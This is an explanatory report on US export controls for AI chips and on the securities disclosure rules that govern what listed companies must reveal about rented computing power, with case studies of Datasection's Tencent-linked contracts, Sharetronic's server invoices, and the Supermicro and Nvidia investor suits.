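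Chipmakers question whether the tracking technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a House Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang has since told the Senate that Nvidia is deploying tracking software called Fleet Intelligence to curb smuggling. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

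The bill would also require disclosure. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorized chip movements and changes of end user. If the department counted a new remote tenant as a new end user, these reports could cover rentals that a location check cannot detect, though chipmakers would still have to learn about the tenant from the operator.

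By December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, along with two other bills on chip sales and chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three had changed very little. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not by then.

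## What US securities law requires listed firms to disclose

Supermicro is a listed company, so after the March 2026 indictment its shareholders could argue in court that it should have told them about the sales to China. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no rule specifically for rented computing power or restricted chips, so companies have to work out whether more general disclosure duties cover either.

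Most of those duties are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. They apply to a company's annual report (Form 10-K), and many also apply to its quarterly reports and the documents it files to sell new shares. Nearly all of them depend on whether the information is material.

### What counts as material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on the sale of their company's assets. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The court rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because cautious companies would then publish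 everything. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has cited the case's warning about an avalanche of immaterial information as a reason to cut disclosure rules, according to JD Supra's *SEC Announces Regulation S-K Review, Which Could Significantly Reduce Required Disclosures*.

Basic v. Levinson (1988) extended the test to people buying and selling shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. The court said that the importance of a possible event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be disastrous.

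A small sum can be material too. Accountants often start by asking whether an error exceeds 5 percent of the relevant figure, but SEC staff warned in 1999 that this test isn't enough on its own. An error below 5 percent may be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction or affects the company's compliance with regulations. The guidance covers financial statements, though lawyers consider similar factors for other disclosures.

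### The business and its contracts

Item 101 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100*, requires a company to describe its business. The description can include the company's dependence on particular customers, and must include any material effects that complying with government regulations has on its capital spending, earnings and competitive position. A developer that had to move its AI training out of Malaysia because of the Remote Access Rule might have to disclose the cost, but could leave the move out if the cost was small.

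Item 102 covers the location and general character of a company's main physical properties. It would apply to an important data center that the company owns or leases, but it is less clear whether it would apply to chips the company rents in someone else's building.

Item 601, which appears in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.600*, requires a company to publicly file the full text of any material contract made outside the ordinary course of business. An AI developer rents computing power in the ordinary course, so it would normally have to file the lease only if its business was "substantially dependent" on it. The developer's cloud provider is more likely to meet that condition, because one customer can provide most of a young cloud company's revenue. Either company may redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential, but the SEC can ask for the unredacted version.

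### The list of subsidiaries

Companies also attach a list of subsidiaries to the annual report, as Exhibit 21. The list must give each subsidiary's name, place of incorporation and any other names it trades under. The company does not have to say what the subsidiaries do, so a reader could find a Singapore subsidiary on the list without learning that it rents chips.

A company may omit subsidiaries if all the omitted ones, treated as a single company, would not be "significant". eCFR's *Part 210* contains the definition. Outside acquisitions and sales, a subsidiary is significant if it passes any one of these tests:

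- the group's investments in the subsidiary and advances to it exceed 10 percent of the group's total assets;
- the group's share of the subsidiary's assets exceeds 10 percent of the group's total assets;
- the group's share of the subsidiary's pre-tax income and its share of the subsidiary's revenue each exceed 10 percent of the group's figures.

Dealings within the group do not count toward the subsidiary's assets, income or revenue, so a subsidiary that rents chips only for its parent may have almost nothing that counts. The group's accounts still include its costs, but investors cannot distinguish them from the group's other costs.

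A second exemption covers wholly owned subsidiaries in the same line of business, such as chain stores. The company can report how many operate in the United States and how many abroad instead of naming them. A cloud company with a separate subsidiary for each data center could perhaps use this exemption.

### Revenue by country and major customers

US accounting standards require a company to disclose its revenue from its home country, from all foreign countries together, and from any single foreign country where the amount is material. The company chooses how to assign sales to countries and explains its choice. That choice can change the reported figures because a customer's billing address may be in a different country from the servers, as with Nvidia's sales to buyers in Singapore.

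A company can leave out the country figures if producing them would be impracticable, but it must disclose the omission. Deloitte expects this to be rare (*5.6 Impracticability*). SEC staff often write to companies with questions about their figures for individual countries and major customers, according to EY (2026). The staff later publish these letters and the companies' replies, which sometimes contain more detail than the original filing.

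If one customer provides at least 10 percent of revenue, the company must disclose that fact and the amount, but it need not name the customer. Customers under common control count as one, so an operator that knew two of its tenants belonged to ByteDance would have to combine the revenue from both.

These rules apply to the company that receives the rent. A tenant's rent is an expense, so even a large lease abroad would not appear in its revenue figures. A developer that bought its own servers might have to include them in another required figure, the value of its long-lived assets in each foreign country where that value is material.

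### Risks and known trends

Item 105 requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky. The SEC discourages them from including risks that could apply to any company, and any they do include belong at the end under a separate heading. A company that depends on foreign chips should therefore explain how export controls affect its own business, but it doesn't have to name its suppliers or give their locations unless those details are material.

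Item 303 requires management to discuss the company's results, including known trends and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect, according to Deloitte's *4.3 Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The SEC places "reasonably likely" between a remote chance and better-than-even odds. A cloud operator that expects to lose its largest Chinese tenant on February 17, 2027, for lack of a license would probably have to discuss the lost revenue beforehand. It could omit a loss that management considered remote.

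Companies must report only certain events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. One is the early termination of a material contract made outside the ordinary course of business, a category that includes contracts on which the business substantially depends. A cloud landlord would therefore generally have to file the form if its main tenant ended its lease early, but not if the lease expired. The form has no category for a letter from BIS. Companies can report such a letter voluntarily, and stock exchanges generally expect them to publish material news promptly.

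### Silence and half-truths

A company that fails to disclose required information may not have to compensate investors. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). One of Macquarie's subsidiaries stored a type of fuel oil that typically contains about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulfur limit for fuel used at sea from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss this limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell 41 percent.

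Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the limit. It sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against securities fraud, which prohibits both false statements and omissions that make the "statements made" misleading. The court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Investors suing under it must therefore identify a company statement that was misleading without the missing fact, because a breach of Item 303 is not enough by itself.

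Suppose a Chinese developer writes in its annual report, "We train our models in our own data centers in China." If that is true of most of its models, but the developer trained its most important one on rented chips in Malaysia, the sentence could be a half-truth, and investors could sue if the missing fact was material. If the developer had written nothing in the report about where it trains its models, investors probably could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b).

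Risk warnings can also mislead. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that someone might misuse its users' data when someone already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. A chip seller is in a similar position if it warns that it "could" face an export investigation when it has already received a subpoena.

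The SEC can enforce its disclosure rules even when investors cannot sue over a violation. Section 11 of the Securities Act also lets investors sue if a registration statement, the document a company files to sell shares to the public, omits a required material fact. A cloud operator going public therefore has more reason to disclose a questionable Chinese customer than one only filing an annual report.

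### Uncharged violations and reports to BIS

A federal appeals court in New York held in City of Pontiac v. UBS (2014) that companies have no general duty to disclose wrongdoing that no authority has charged or proved. That rule does not protect a company that makes misleading statements about its compliance, and specific disclosure duties can still apply.

Item 103 covers material legal proceedings, including those "known to be contemplated by governmental authorities". An ordinary investigation usually does not count. In 2012, a trial court in New York held that Goldman Sachs did not have to disclose under Item 103 that SEC staff had told it they intended to recommend charges, because the agency had not yet decided to bring any. A proposed charging letter from BIS is more likely to count, since it lists the charges the agency intends to bring. The hard-drive maker Seagate disclosed such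 a letter in October 2022, six months before it agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei.

SEC disclosure rules are stricter for pollution than for export violations. If a government is a party to an environmental case, the company must disclose any possible fine of $300,000 or more, though it can choose a different threshold of up to $1 million. Export cases have no such dollar threshold, so a company can omit a much larger possible fine if it is immaterial to the company.

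In the financial statements, a separate test applies to loss contingencies (possible losses from past events). A company records a loss if it is probable and the amount can reasonably be estimated. If a material loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note to the accounts. If the other side has shown no sign of knowing about a possible claim, the company needs a note only if it is probable that someone will bring the claim and reasonably possible that the company will lose.

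A voluntary self-disclosure to BIS can therefore change what investors learn. Suppose a listed operator discovers that it may have needed a license for a lease it signed in 2024. While BIS is unaware of the problem, the operator might reasonably conclude that a claim is not probable and leave the matter out of the notes to its financial statements. If it reports the lease and BIS responds with questions, the lower threshold applies, and the operator must describe any material loss that is reasonably possible. No SEC rule requires it to publish the report or to tell investors that it made one.

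The operator might have to disclose something earlier if its income depended on the violation. For example, if a fifth of its revenue came from a lease it believed to be unlawful, it would have good reason to treat that revenue as a known uncertainty, even if BIS had not found out. Executives who knew about a material violation could not trade the company's shares until investors knew too.

### Foreign issuers

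Most large Chinese internet groups listed in New York, including Alibaba, file annual reports on Form 20-F as foreign private issuers. A foreign company generally has this status unless Americans hold most of its voting shares and it has another strong tie to the United States, such as a mostly American board. ByteDance has no publicly traded shares and does not file these reports.

| Subject | Rules for American companies | Equivalent for foreign private issuers |
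|---|---|---|
| Business | Item 101 | Form 20-F, Item 4 |
| Risk factors | Item 105 | Form 20-F, Item 3 |
| Known trends | Item 303 | Form 20-F, Item 5 |
| Legal proceedings | Item 103 | Form 20-F, Item 8 |
| Subsidiaries | Exhibit 21 | Form 20-F, Item 4 and Exhibit 8 |
| Sudden events | Form 8-K | Form 6-K |

Foreign and domestic issuers face mostly similar disclosure triggers. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Discussion and Analysis* applies the same advice on known trends to Item 5 of Form 20-F, which covers foreign issuers, as to Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which covers domestic ones. The bigger difference is timing, because foreign issuers do not have to file quarterly reports with the SEC. They use Form 6-K mainly for material information that they already publish at home, give to a stock exchange or send to shareholders. If a foreign developer signs a lease in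 January and does none of these things, it might not disclose the lease until the following year's annual report, if it has to disclose it at all.

Many foreign issuers use international accounting standards instead of American ones. Grant Thornton explains that the international standards also require revenue figures for the home country and for foreign countries. The exception differs slightly from the American one in that Australia's version of the standard, in AASB's *Entity-wide disclosures*, lets a company omit the figures if it does not have the information and collecting it would cost too much.

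### A lease of 800 chips

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai has its shares listed in New York, with $10 billion in annual revenue and $10 billion in total assets. It files the same forms as an American company. Its Singapore subsidiary rents 800 H100s from an independent data center in Norway:

- Computing power: 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP
- Annual cost at an assumed $2 per chip-hour: 800 × 8,760 hours × $2 = $14.0 million
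- Share of revenue: $14.0 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.14 percent

The lease exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in section 744.24, so the data center or its supplier may need a license. The cost to the tenant's shareholders is tiny, since the rent would have to exceed $71 per chip-hour to reach 5 percent of the tenant's revenue.

The table shows which duties would probably apply. Its last column assumes that the lease could lead BIS to put the company on the Entity List.

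| Duty | Ordinary lease | Lease that risks an Entity List designation |
|---|---|---|
| Business description | No disclosure | Possible, if the risk is already affecting the business |
| Contract as an exhibit | No disclosure | Still unlikely |
| Exhibit 21 | The company can probably omit the subsidiary | Same |
| Revenue by country and major customers | Nothing, because rent is an expense | Same |
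| Risk factors | No specific disclosure | Probably a specific warning |
| Known trends | No disclosure | Only if a designation is reasonably likely |
| Legal proceedings | No disclosure | Only if the company knows that the government contemplates a material proceeding |
| Loss contingencies | No disclosure | Only if a material loss is reasonably possible |

If other subsidiaries like this one each had $14 million in assets, the company could leave out 71 of them before their combined assets exceeded 10 percent of the group's.

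A fine would not change much either, since the usual legal maximum for a year's rent would be about $28 million, or 0.28 percent of revenue. The tenant might not have to pay it, because the supplier or operator is normally responsible for the license.

Suppose an Entity List designation would cost the company $2 billion a year in sales because its products depend on American chips and software, and management puts the chance of designation at 5 percent. The expected loss is $100 million a year, about seven times the rent. Courts do not use a fixed cutoff, but under Basic v. Levinson a 5 percent chance of losing a fifth of revenue could well be material. If it is, the company would have to disclose the risk under Item 105, even if 5 percent is too low to be "reasonably likely" under Item 303.

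The company would struggle to estimate that chance, because BIS does not normally warn companies before listing them. It could also satisfy Item 105 by warning that its use of leased computing power abroad might lead to US restrictions. Investors would learn about the danger, but BIS could not use the warning to find the data center or calculate its aggregate TPP.

The same lease would look very different in the data center operator's filings. If the operator had $33 million in revenue, about as much as Nscale had in 2025, roughly 42 percent of it would come from the Shanghai company. A listed operator would have to disclose that it had such a customer and might have to file the contract. The Shanghai company would pass the 10 percent threshold for a major customer at any operator with less than about $140 million in revenue.

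### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The SEC made no significant changes to its disclosure rules in 2025, according to Mintz's *Preparation For 2025 Fiscal Year-End SEC Filings And 2026 Annual Shareholder Meetings* (2025). On January 13, 2026, it announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, which Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review of Regulation S-K* (2026) calls a significant reform initiative. SEC Chairman Atkins said the rules had expanded dramatically since 1982 and often produced information that did not matter to investors.

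A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports that in May the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report instead of three quarterly ones. Another proposal would raise the threshold for full disclosure from $700 million to $2 billion and give newly listed companies at least five years of lighter requirements. The SEC estimates that about 81 percent of reporting companies would fall below the new threshold. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* describes a November 13, 2026 proposal on executives' pay.

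None of these proposals was in force in late November 2026, and A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027. Semiannual reporting would probably affect news about foreign computing power most directly, because a company could wait longer to describe a new license problem or the loss of a lease that did not require a Form 8-K. Atkins also wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure. If the SEC applied that standard to Exhibit 21, a company might be able to leave out even a large subsidiary that it considered unimportant to investors.

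### Lawsuits against Supermicro and Nvidia

Supermicro's shares fell by $10.26, or 33 percent, after the March 2026 indictment, according to BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors. A shareholder filed a proposed class action in California on March 25. The suit accuses the company and top executives of concealing the smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supermicro Investor Sues Over Affiliates' AI Smuggling Charges* (2026). BLB&G later filed another suit over the same events.

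According to Robbins Geller, another firm that represents investors, Supermicro allegedly failed to disclose that a significant portion of its server sales went to companies based in China, that those sales broke US export laws, and that its compliance controls had material weaknesses. After Macquarie, the plaintiffs have to show that these omissions made Supermicro's statements misleading. That may be easiest for the alleged weaknesses if Supermicro had told investors that its controls worked.

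The fall in the share price is good evidence that investors considered the news important, but not that Supermicro had misled them earlier. The plaintiffs must also show that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about whether they were. Liaw's seniority helps their case, since he was both a director and senior vice president of business development, according to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). But the alleged replicas were meant to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff.

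Investors generally cannot demand a company's internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. If the Supermicro suits survive, the plaintiffs could obtain emails and customer records that the company would not have to include in an SEC filing.

Supermicro shareholders had already brought a separate fraud case, covering shares bought between November 2020 and October 2024, according to BLB&G's *In re Super Micro Computer, Inc. Securities Litigation*. The SEC had also fined the company $17.5 million in 2020, but that was for accounting violations, including recording revenue too early.

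A 2022 SEC case against Nvidia concerned disclosure about who was using its chips, although it had nothing to do with export controls. The SEC found that Nvidia had not told investors how much of its gaming business's growth in 2017 came from cryptocurrency miners buying its graphics cards. Nvidia had mentioned miners' demand when discussing another part of its business, which gave the impression that miners were not an important reason for the growth in gaming. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

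Investors sued Nvidia over its statements about the same miners. A trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal without a ruling, so the suit could continue. A chipmaker could face a similar claim if it reported strong demand from Southeast Asian cloud companies while knowing that most of that demand came from Chinese developers who might soon lose access.

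## What company filings have revealed

Until 2025 Datasection, a small company listed in Tokyo, mainly sold data analysis and marketing services. That July it announced it was buying 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Its filings since then have disclosed prices, quantities, cities and the share capital of its business partner, but not the name of its customer.

### Datasection's announcements

The Tokyo Stock Exchange requires listed companies to announce major decisions promptly. They must also revise a published forecast if they expect sales to differ from it by at least 10 percent, or profit by at least 30 percent. Datasection had sales of only ¥2.9 billion (about $20 million) in the year to March 2025, so almost any AI cluster would have been big enough to require an announcement.

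Datasection (2025) said on July 4 that the chips would go into 625 servers in Osaka, supplied by GIGA Computing of Taiwan. It described the potential client as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". Six days later, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) gave the price as $135.3 million a year for three years, a total of $406 million, or about $3.09 per chip-hour. The 5,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 180 million, 15 times the threshold BIS adopted the following year.

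Datasection signed with NowNaw Japan rather than directly with the customer. NowNaw is a Tokyo company founded in October 2022 with share capital of ¥10 million, or about $70,000. One individual owned 90 percent of it, and by August 2026 a different individual held that stake. Datasection withheld NowNaw's finances and the customer's identity, citing confidentiality obligations.

A chip seller could use these details to check NowNaw's ownership, but not to identify the end customer. Japanese accounting standards can also leave the end customer unnamed. They require companies to name any customer that provides at least 10 percent of sales, which is stricter than the American rule, but a company can comply by naming an intermediary. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that Datasection's results named NowNaw as the source of ¥30.5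 billion in revenue, about 91 percent of the company's sales in the year to March 2026.

In October 2025 Datasection announced another contract with the same unnamed customer, worth $800 million over three years, for a data center in Sydney. The customer later agreed to newer B300 chips. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), this raised the price to $891 million, plus $74 million for setting up a cluster "dedicated exclusively to the Customer". That wording rules out a site shared by hundreds of small tenants.

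### How journalists identified Tencent

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the customer was Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat. According to Wccftech, which quotes the report, people familiar with the matter described contracts worth more than $1.2 billion and access to a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. Tencent accessed the chips through a third party.

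Datasection had already published most of this, and the journalists mainly added the customer's name. The Osaka contract and the original Sydney contract total $1.206 billion, and 5,000 B200s plus the 10,000 B300s planned for Sydney make 15,000 chips.

Barron's also named Tencent, citing one person familiar with the matter. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told the magazine, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. Both identifications rest on anonymous sources, possibly the same ones, and Datasection has not confirmed them.

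The deal appeared lawful at the time. Datasection told the Financial Times that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. It is unclear whether either knew about Tencent when giving approval. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classes the deal as a hazard because nobody had reported any actual harm. The word "circumvents" in its title overstates the evidence, unless it means avoiding the purpose of the controls without breaking them.

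### Chips that belonged to someone else

Datasection's Osaka site was late. The company's *Notice Regarding Revision to Earnings Forecast* (2025) explained that the customer wanted more computing power sooner, so Datasection had been providing it since September with servers owned by other AI infrastructure companies. Investors who read only the contract announcements could easily have thought that the customer was using Datasection's own chips by the end of 2025.

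The Financial Times said Tencent alone was already using the B200s near Osaka. That is hard to reconcile with Datasection's statements. In late November the company expected the site to be ready in December, and Datasection (2026) later said servers for its first Japanese project would be delivered between May and July 2026. By May the project had moved to Inzai, near Tokyo, and would use B300s. w.media also lists a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. These may be the chips that Datasection first planned to install in Osaka, but w.media does not connect the two.

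The borrowed servers were probably a large cluster. Datasection later disclosed that the additional order brought in an average of $33.2 million a month from January to March 2026. It did not give the number of chips, but the price in the Osaka contract allows a rough estimate:

- Price per B200 in the Osaka contract: $135.3 million ÷ 5,000 ÷ 12 = about $2,256 a month
- Chips that $33.2 million would rent at that price: about 14,700
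- Aggregate TPP, if they were all B200s: 14,700 × 36,000 = about 529 million

The estimate would be too high if the customer paid more per chip for the borrowed servers, and the servers might have contained a different chip model. Even if the estimate is three times too high, the cluster was about 15 times the new threshold.

Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter*, published on August 14, 2026, described the owner of these servers only as a "leading overseas company". Datasection bought the capacity through Inno Japan, a company that NowNaw had set up. NowNaw and its affiliate were therefore on both sides of the arrangement, with one buying computing power from the overseas owner for Datasection and the other reselling it to the customer.

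### The lost order and the Remote Access Rule

The August notice also announced that Datasection was leaving the arrangement, retroactive to April 1. It attributed the decision to "various circumstances". NowNaw agreed to pay Datasection $35 million for structuring and referring the project, a fee based on the gross profit Datasection would have earned over the remaining 18 months.

The size of the fee suggests that the customer kept renting the servers without Datasection as an intermediary, because NowNaw would have had little reason to pay so much for business that had ended. If so, a cluster of perhaps 15,000 chips dropped out of Tokyo's disclosure system without any change for its users.

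Datasection had forecast ¥79.9 billion from the order for the year to March 2027, nearly half of its expected sales. It still left the forecast unchanged in August, saying it expected new orders to make up the difference. Tokyo's 10 percent rule depends on what a company expects, so an optimistic company can revise its forecast later than it otherwise would.

Three months later, on November 16, the company cut the forecast by 89 percent, from ¥162.2 billion to ¥17.3 billion, just as BIS was announcing the Remote Access Rule. 日本時事新聞's *データセクション、売上高予想を1622億円から173億円に下げ 最終赤字15億円へ* (2026), a detailed account of the filings, attributes the cut to the lost order and to delays at data centers. Datasection had also lost an overseas site when the building's owner ended the agreement, after talks with the customer about switching from B200s to B300s had dragged on. An Australian subsidiary took part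 in the decision to accept the termination, so the site was presumably in Sydney.

EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026) notes that the filing did not mention Tencent. Neither account reports that Datasection mentioned US export controls.

Datasection's lost order ended months before the new rule existed, so the dates do not support blaming the rule for the loss. Some coverage blamed it anyway. 聯合新聞網's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*, from the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, presented Datasection as the first major casualty of the expanded US controls. Datasection's shares fell by half in four days, to ¥627 on November 20, about a tenth of their highest price. The forecast and the rule came out in the same week, so the fall does not show which worried investors more.

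The rule could still hurt Datasection. Tencent is a covered company because it is headquartered in Shenzhen, so a cluster of thousands of B200s for its use now requires a license. According to AnJie Broad's law firm alert *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), it is unsettled whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined, but that question does not affect a data center where one covered customer rents 5,000 B200s.

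The new forecast includes ¥10.2 billion from one overseas data center that began operating in October. If the canceled data center was in Sydney, this is probably the Bangkok site. Neither account identifies the tenant, so investors cannot tell whether most of the company's remaining sales depend on a US license.

Customers also paid Datasection in advance. Its balance of prepaid revenue rose by about ¥15.8 billion (roughly $100 million) between March and September 2026, while it was building data centers. The cash-flow line showing this increase does not identify the customers.

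In 2025 Datasection told the Financial Times that it could cancel its contracts if Washington changed the rules. It said demand was so high that it could easily find new customers, and operations might stop for a week at worst. That confidence now looks misplaced, since the orders it was counting on in August to fill an ¥80 billion gap had not arrived by November. Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business could also block Datasection's next chip purchase if Tencent is behind most of NowNaw's payments.

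### Sharetronic's invoices

Sharetronic Data Technology, listed in Shenzhen, sells and rents AI servers inside China. In May and June 2025 it sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, about $300,000 each. Bloomberg found the sales in invoices, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* summarizes Bloomberg's report.

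Sharetronic had not published these invoices for shareholders. Tom's Hardware describes them as records from China's State Taxation Administration, and says Sharetronic gave redacted copies to a credit agency when it offered servers as collateral for bank loans. Both can be true, because Chinese companies issue official invoices through the tax authority's system and can reuse them to prove what they own. Most of the copies described the servers only in general terms, but two listed the models.

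The Shenzhen exchange's rules require companies to announce large purchases, and Sharetronic announced major hardware orders. But the exchange generally exempts sales between a listed company and its consolidated subsidiaries, since these sales do not change what the group owns. A shareholder could therefore know that Sharetronic had spent heavily on servers without knowing which chips were in them.

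Lenders often get better information about hardware than shareholders do. Sharetronic's invoices, Speedmatrix's pledge of its assets to an Alibaba subsidiary, and the investor document in which Nscale named ByteDance were all part of loan paperwork. A lender wants to know what it could seize and sell if the borrower stopped paying, so the model and number of servers matter to it.

The invoices are stronger evidence for the Super Micro servers than for the Dell ones. Super Micro's product page lists support for eight H100s or H200s per server, which would make 2,208 chips in total. The United States had barred sales of both chips to China before that server model came out. The Dell model can also hold Nvidia's H20, AMD's MI300X or Intel's Gaudi 3. All of these were under US controls on the invoice dates, as Bloomberg pointed out, but Nvidia could lawfully sell the H20 in China until April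 2025, and an invoice for a later sale within the group does not show when the servers entered the country.

Sharetronic told Bloomberg that all its servers came from "legal and compliant channels" and that it had no business relationship with Super Micro. It refused to identify its suppliers or the buyers, citing client confidentiality. Dell said it had no record of the sales. Nvidia said that Fcloud, a Sharetronic joint venture and official Nvidia cloud partner, would need approval from both governments before acquiring any H200 servers. None of these answers explains how the servers reached Shenzhen. A reseller could have supplied them without Dell or Super Micro knowing.

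Sharetronic's shares fell 20 percent, the exchange's daily limit, after US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a Super Micro co-founder with smuggling.

### Hong Kong prospectuses

Tencent's shares trade in Hong Kong, where a company must announce an acquisition that reaches 5 percent of the company's own size on any of several measures. Ordinary business expenses generally do not count. Even if Tencent had to treat its reported leases as acquisitions, they would be far too small to require an announcement. Under the original terms, the Osaka and Sydney contracts would cost about $402 million a year, less than half a percent of Tencent's 2024 revenue of roughly $92 billion. Datasection, the landlord, had to publish the contracts because they were worth many times its previous annual sales.

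Companies applying to list in Hong Kong have to disclose more. The exchange's guidance on sanctions risk counts export controls as international sanctions. An applicant that has dealt with sanctioned countries or parties must describe the dealings and the legal risk, and promise not to spend the money it raises on such business. The exchange wrote this guidance mainly for companies with customers in countries such as Iran. A developer that rents American chips through a foreign data center may therefore have to disclose the danger as an ordinary business risk rather than under this guidance.

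Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. BIS had put Zhipu on the Entity List a year earlier, accusing it of helping to modernize China's military, and the company had to warn investors about the resulting restrictions. Zhipu reported in its prospectus that it spent about 1.1 billion yuan (roughly $160 million) on computing services in the first half of 2025, around 70 percent of its research and development costs. This is good evidence that Zhipu depends on rented computing power, but calculating the number of chips would require knowing the chip model and the price.

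MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Shanghai, and its Singapore subsidiary, Nanonoble, operates products for users abroad. More than 70 percent of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. A chip seller that received an order from Nanonoble could use MiniMax's prospectus to trace the subsidiary to Shanghai in a few minutes. Tracing a subsidiary of a private company such as ByteDance or Moonshot usually takes more work.

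Hong Kong's rules also require a prospectus to give the share of purchases that comes from the largest supplier and from the five largest together. An AI developer's largest suppliers may well include the cloud companies whose chips it uses. But the developer does not have to name them, and many prospectuses refer to suppliers as "Supplier A" and "Supplier B".

### What Nvidia and AMD told investors

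On April 9, 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China, to other Country Group D:5 countries, or to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries. Nvidia announced this in a Form 8-K four business days later and said the government's reason was the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and the eventual charge was about $4.5 billion. The day after Nvidia's filing, AMD announced a similar license requirement for its MI308 chip, with a possible charge of up to $800 million. Investors learned which products needed licenses and what this would cost the sellers, but neither company named the Chinese buyers waiting for the chips.

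Nvidia's annual revenue figures for individual countries are harder to interpret because it assigned sales to the country where it billed the customer. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in January 2025, it recorded $23.7 billion of revenue in Singapore, 18 percent of its total. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and that it shipped very little there. In August 2025, it added that more than 99 percent of its data center computing revenue billed in Singapore was for customers based in the United States.

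This makes large-scale smuggling through sales billed to Singapore look less likely than it does from the raw figure alone. It does not show who used the chips, because an American cloud company could rent them to a Chinese developer in Malaysia.

In Datasection's first order, several companies stood between Nvidia and the user. GIGA Computing, a Taiwanese manufacturer, supplied the servers, so under the billing method Nvidia probably recorded the chips as revenue from Taiwan. Datasection reported revenue from NowNaw in Japan. If Tencent was the end customer, it recorded the cost among its other expenses. Even if Nvidia, Datasection and Tencent all followed their accounting rules, an investor who read their accounts would not find a sale of American computing power to Tencent.

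Some operators name their customers. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that 62 percent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft and that it had a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. CoreWeave had more commercial reason to name these companies than Nscale had to name ByteDance, because a well-known American tenant reassures investors and lenders.

### Chinese limits on disclosure

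Chinese law restricts what companies may tell foreign authorities. Under Article 177 of China's Securities Law, foreign securities regulators may not investigate or collect evidence directly in China. Companies and individuals need official approval to send documents about their securities business out of China. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. The maximum fine for a serious violation is 5 million yuan, about $700,000.

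Under another set of rules, in force since March 2023, a company planning to list abroad needs approval before it gives state secrets to foreign regulators, or to the bankers and auditors working on its share sale. The rules also apply when the listing company is an offshore holding company, as with MiniMax. A developer that built models for a Chinese government agency might not be free to describe the contract or the computing power used for it.

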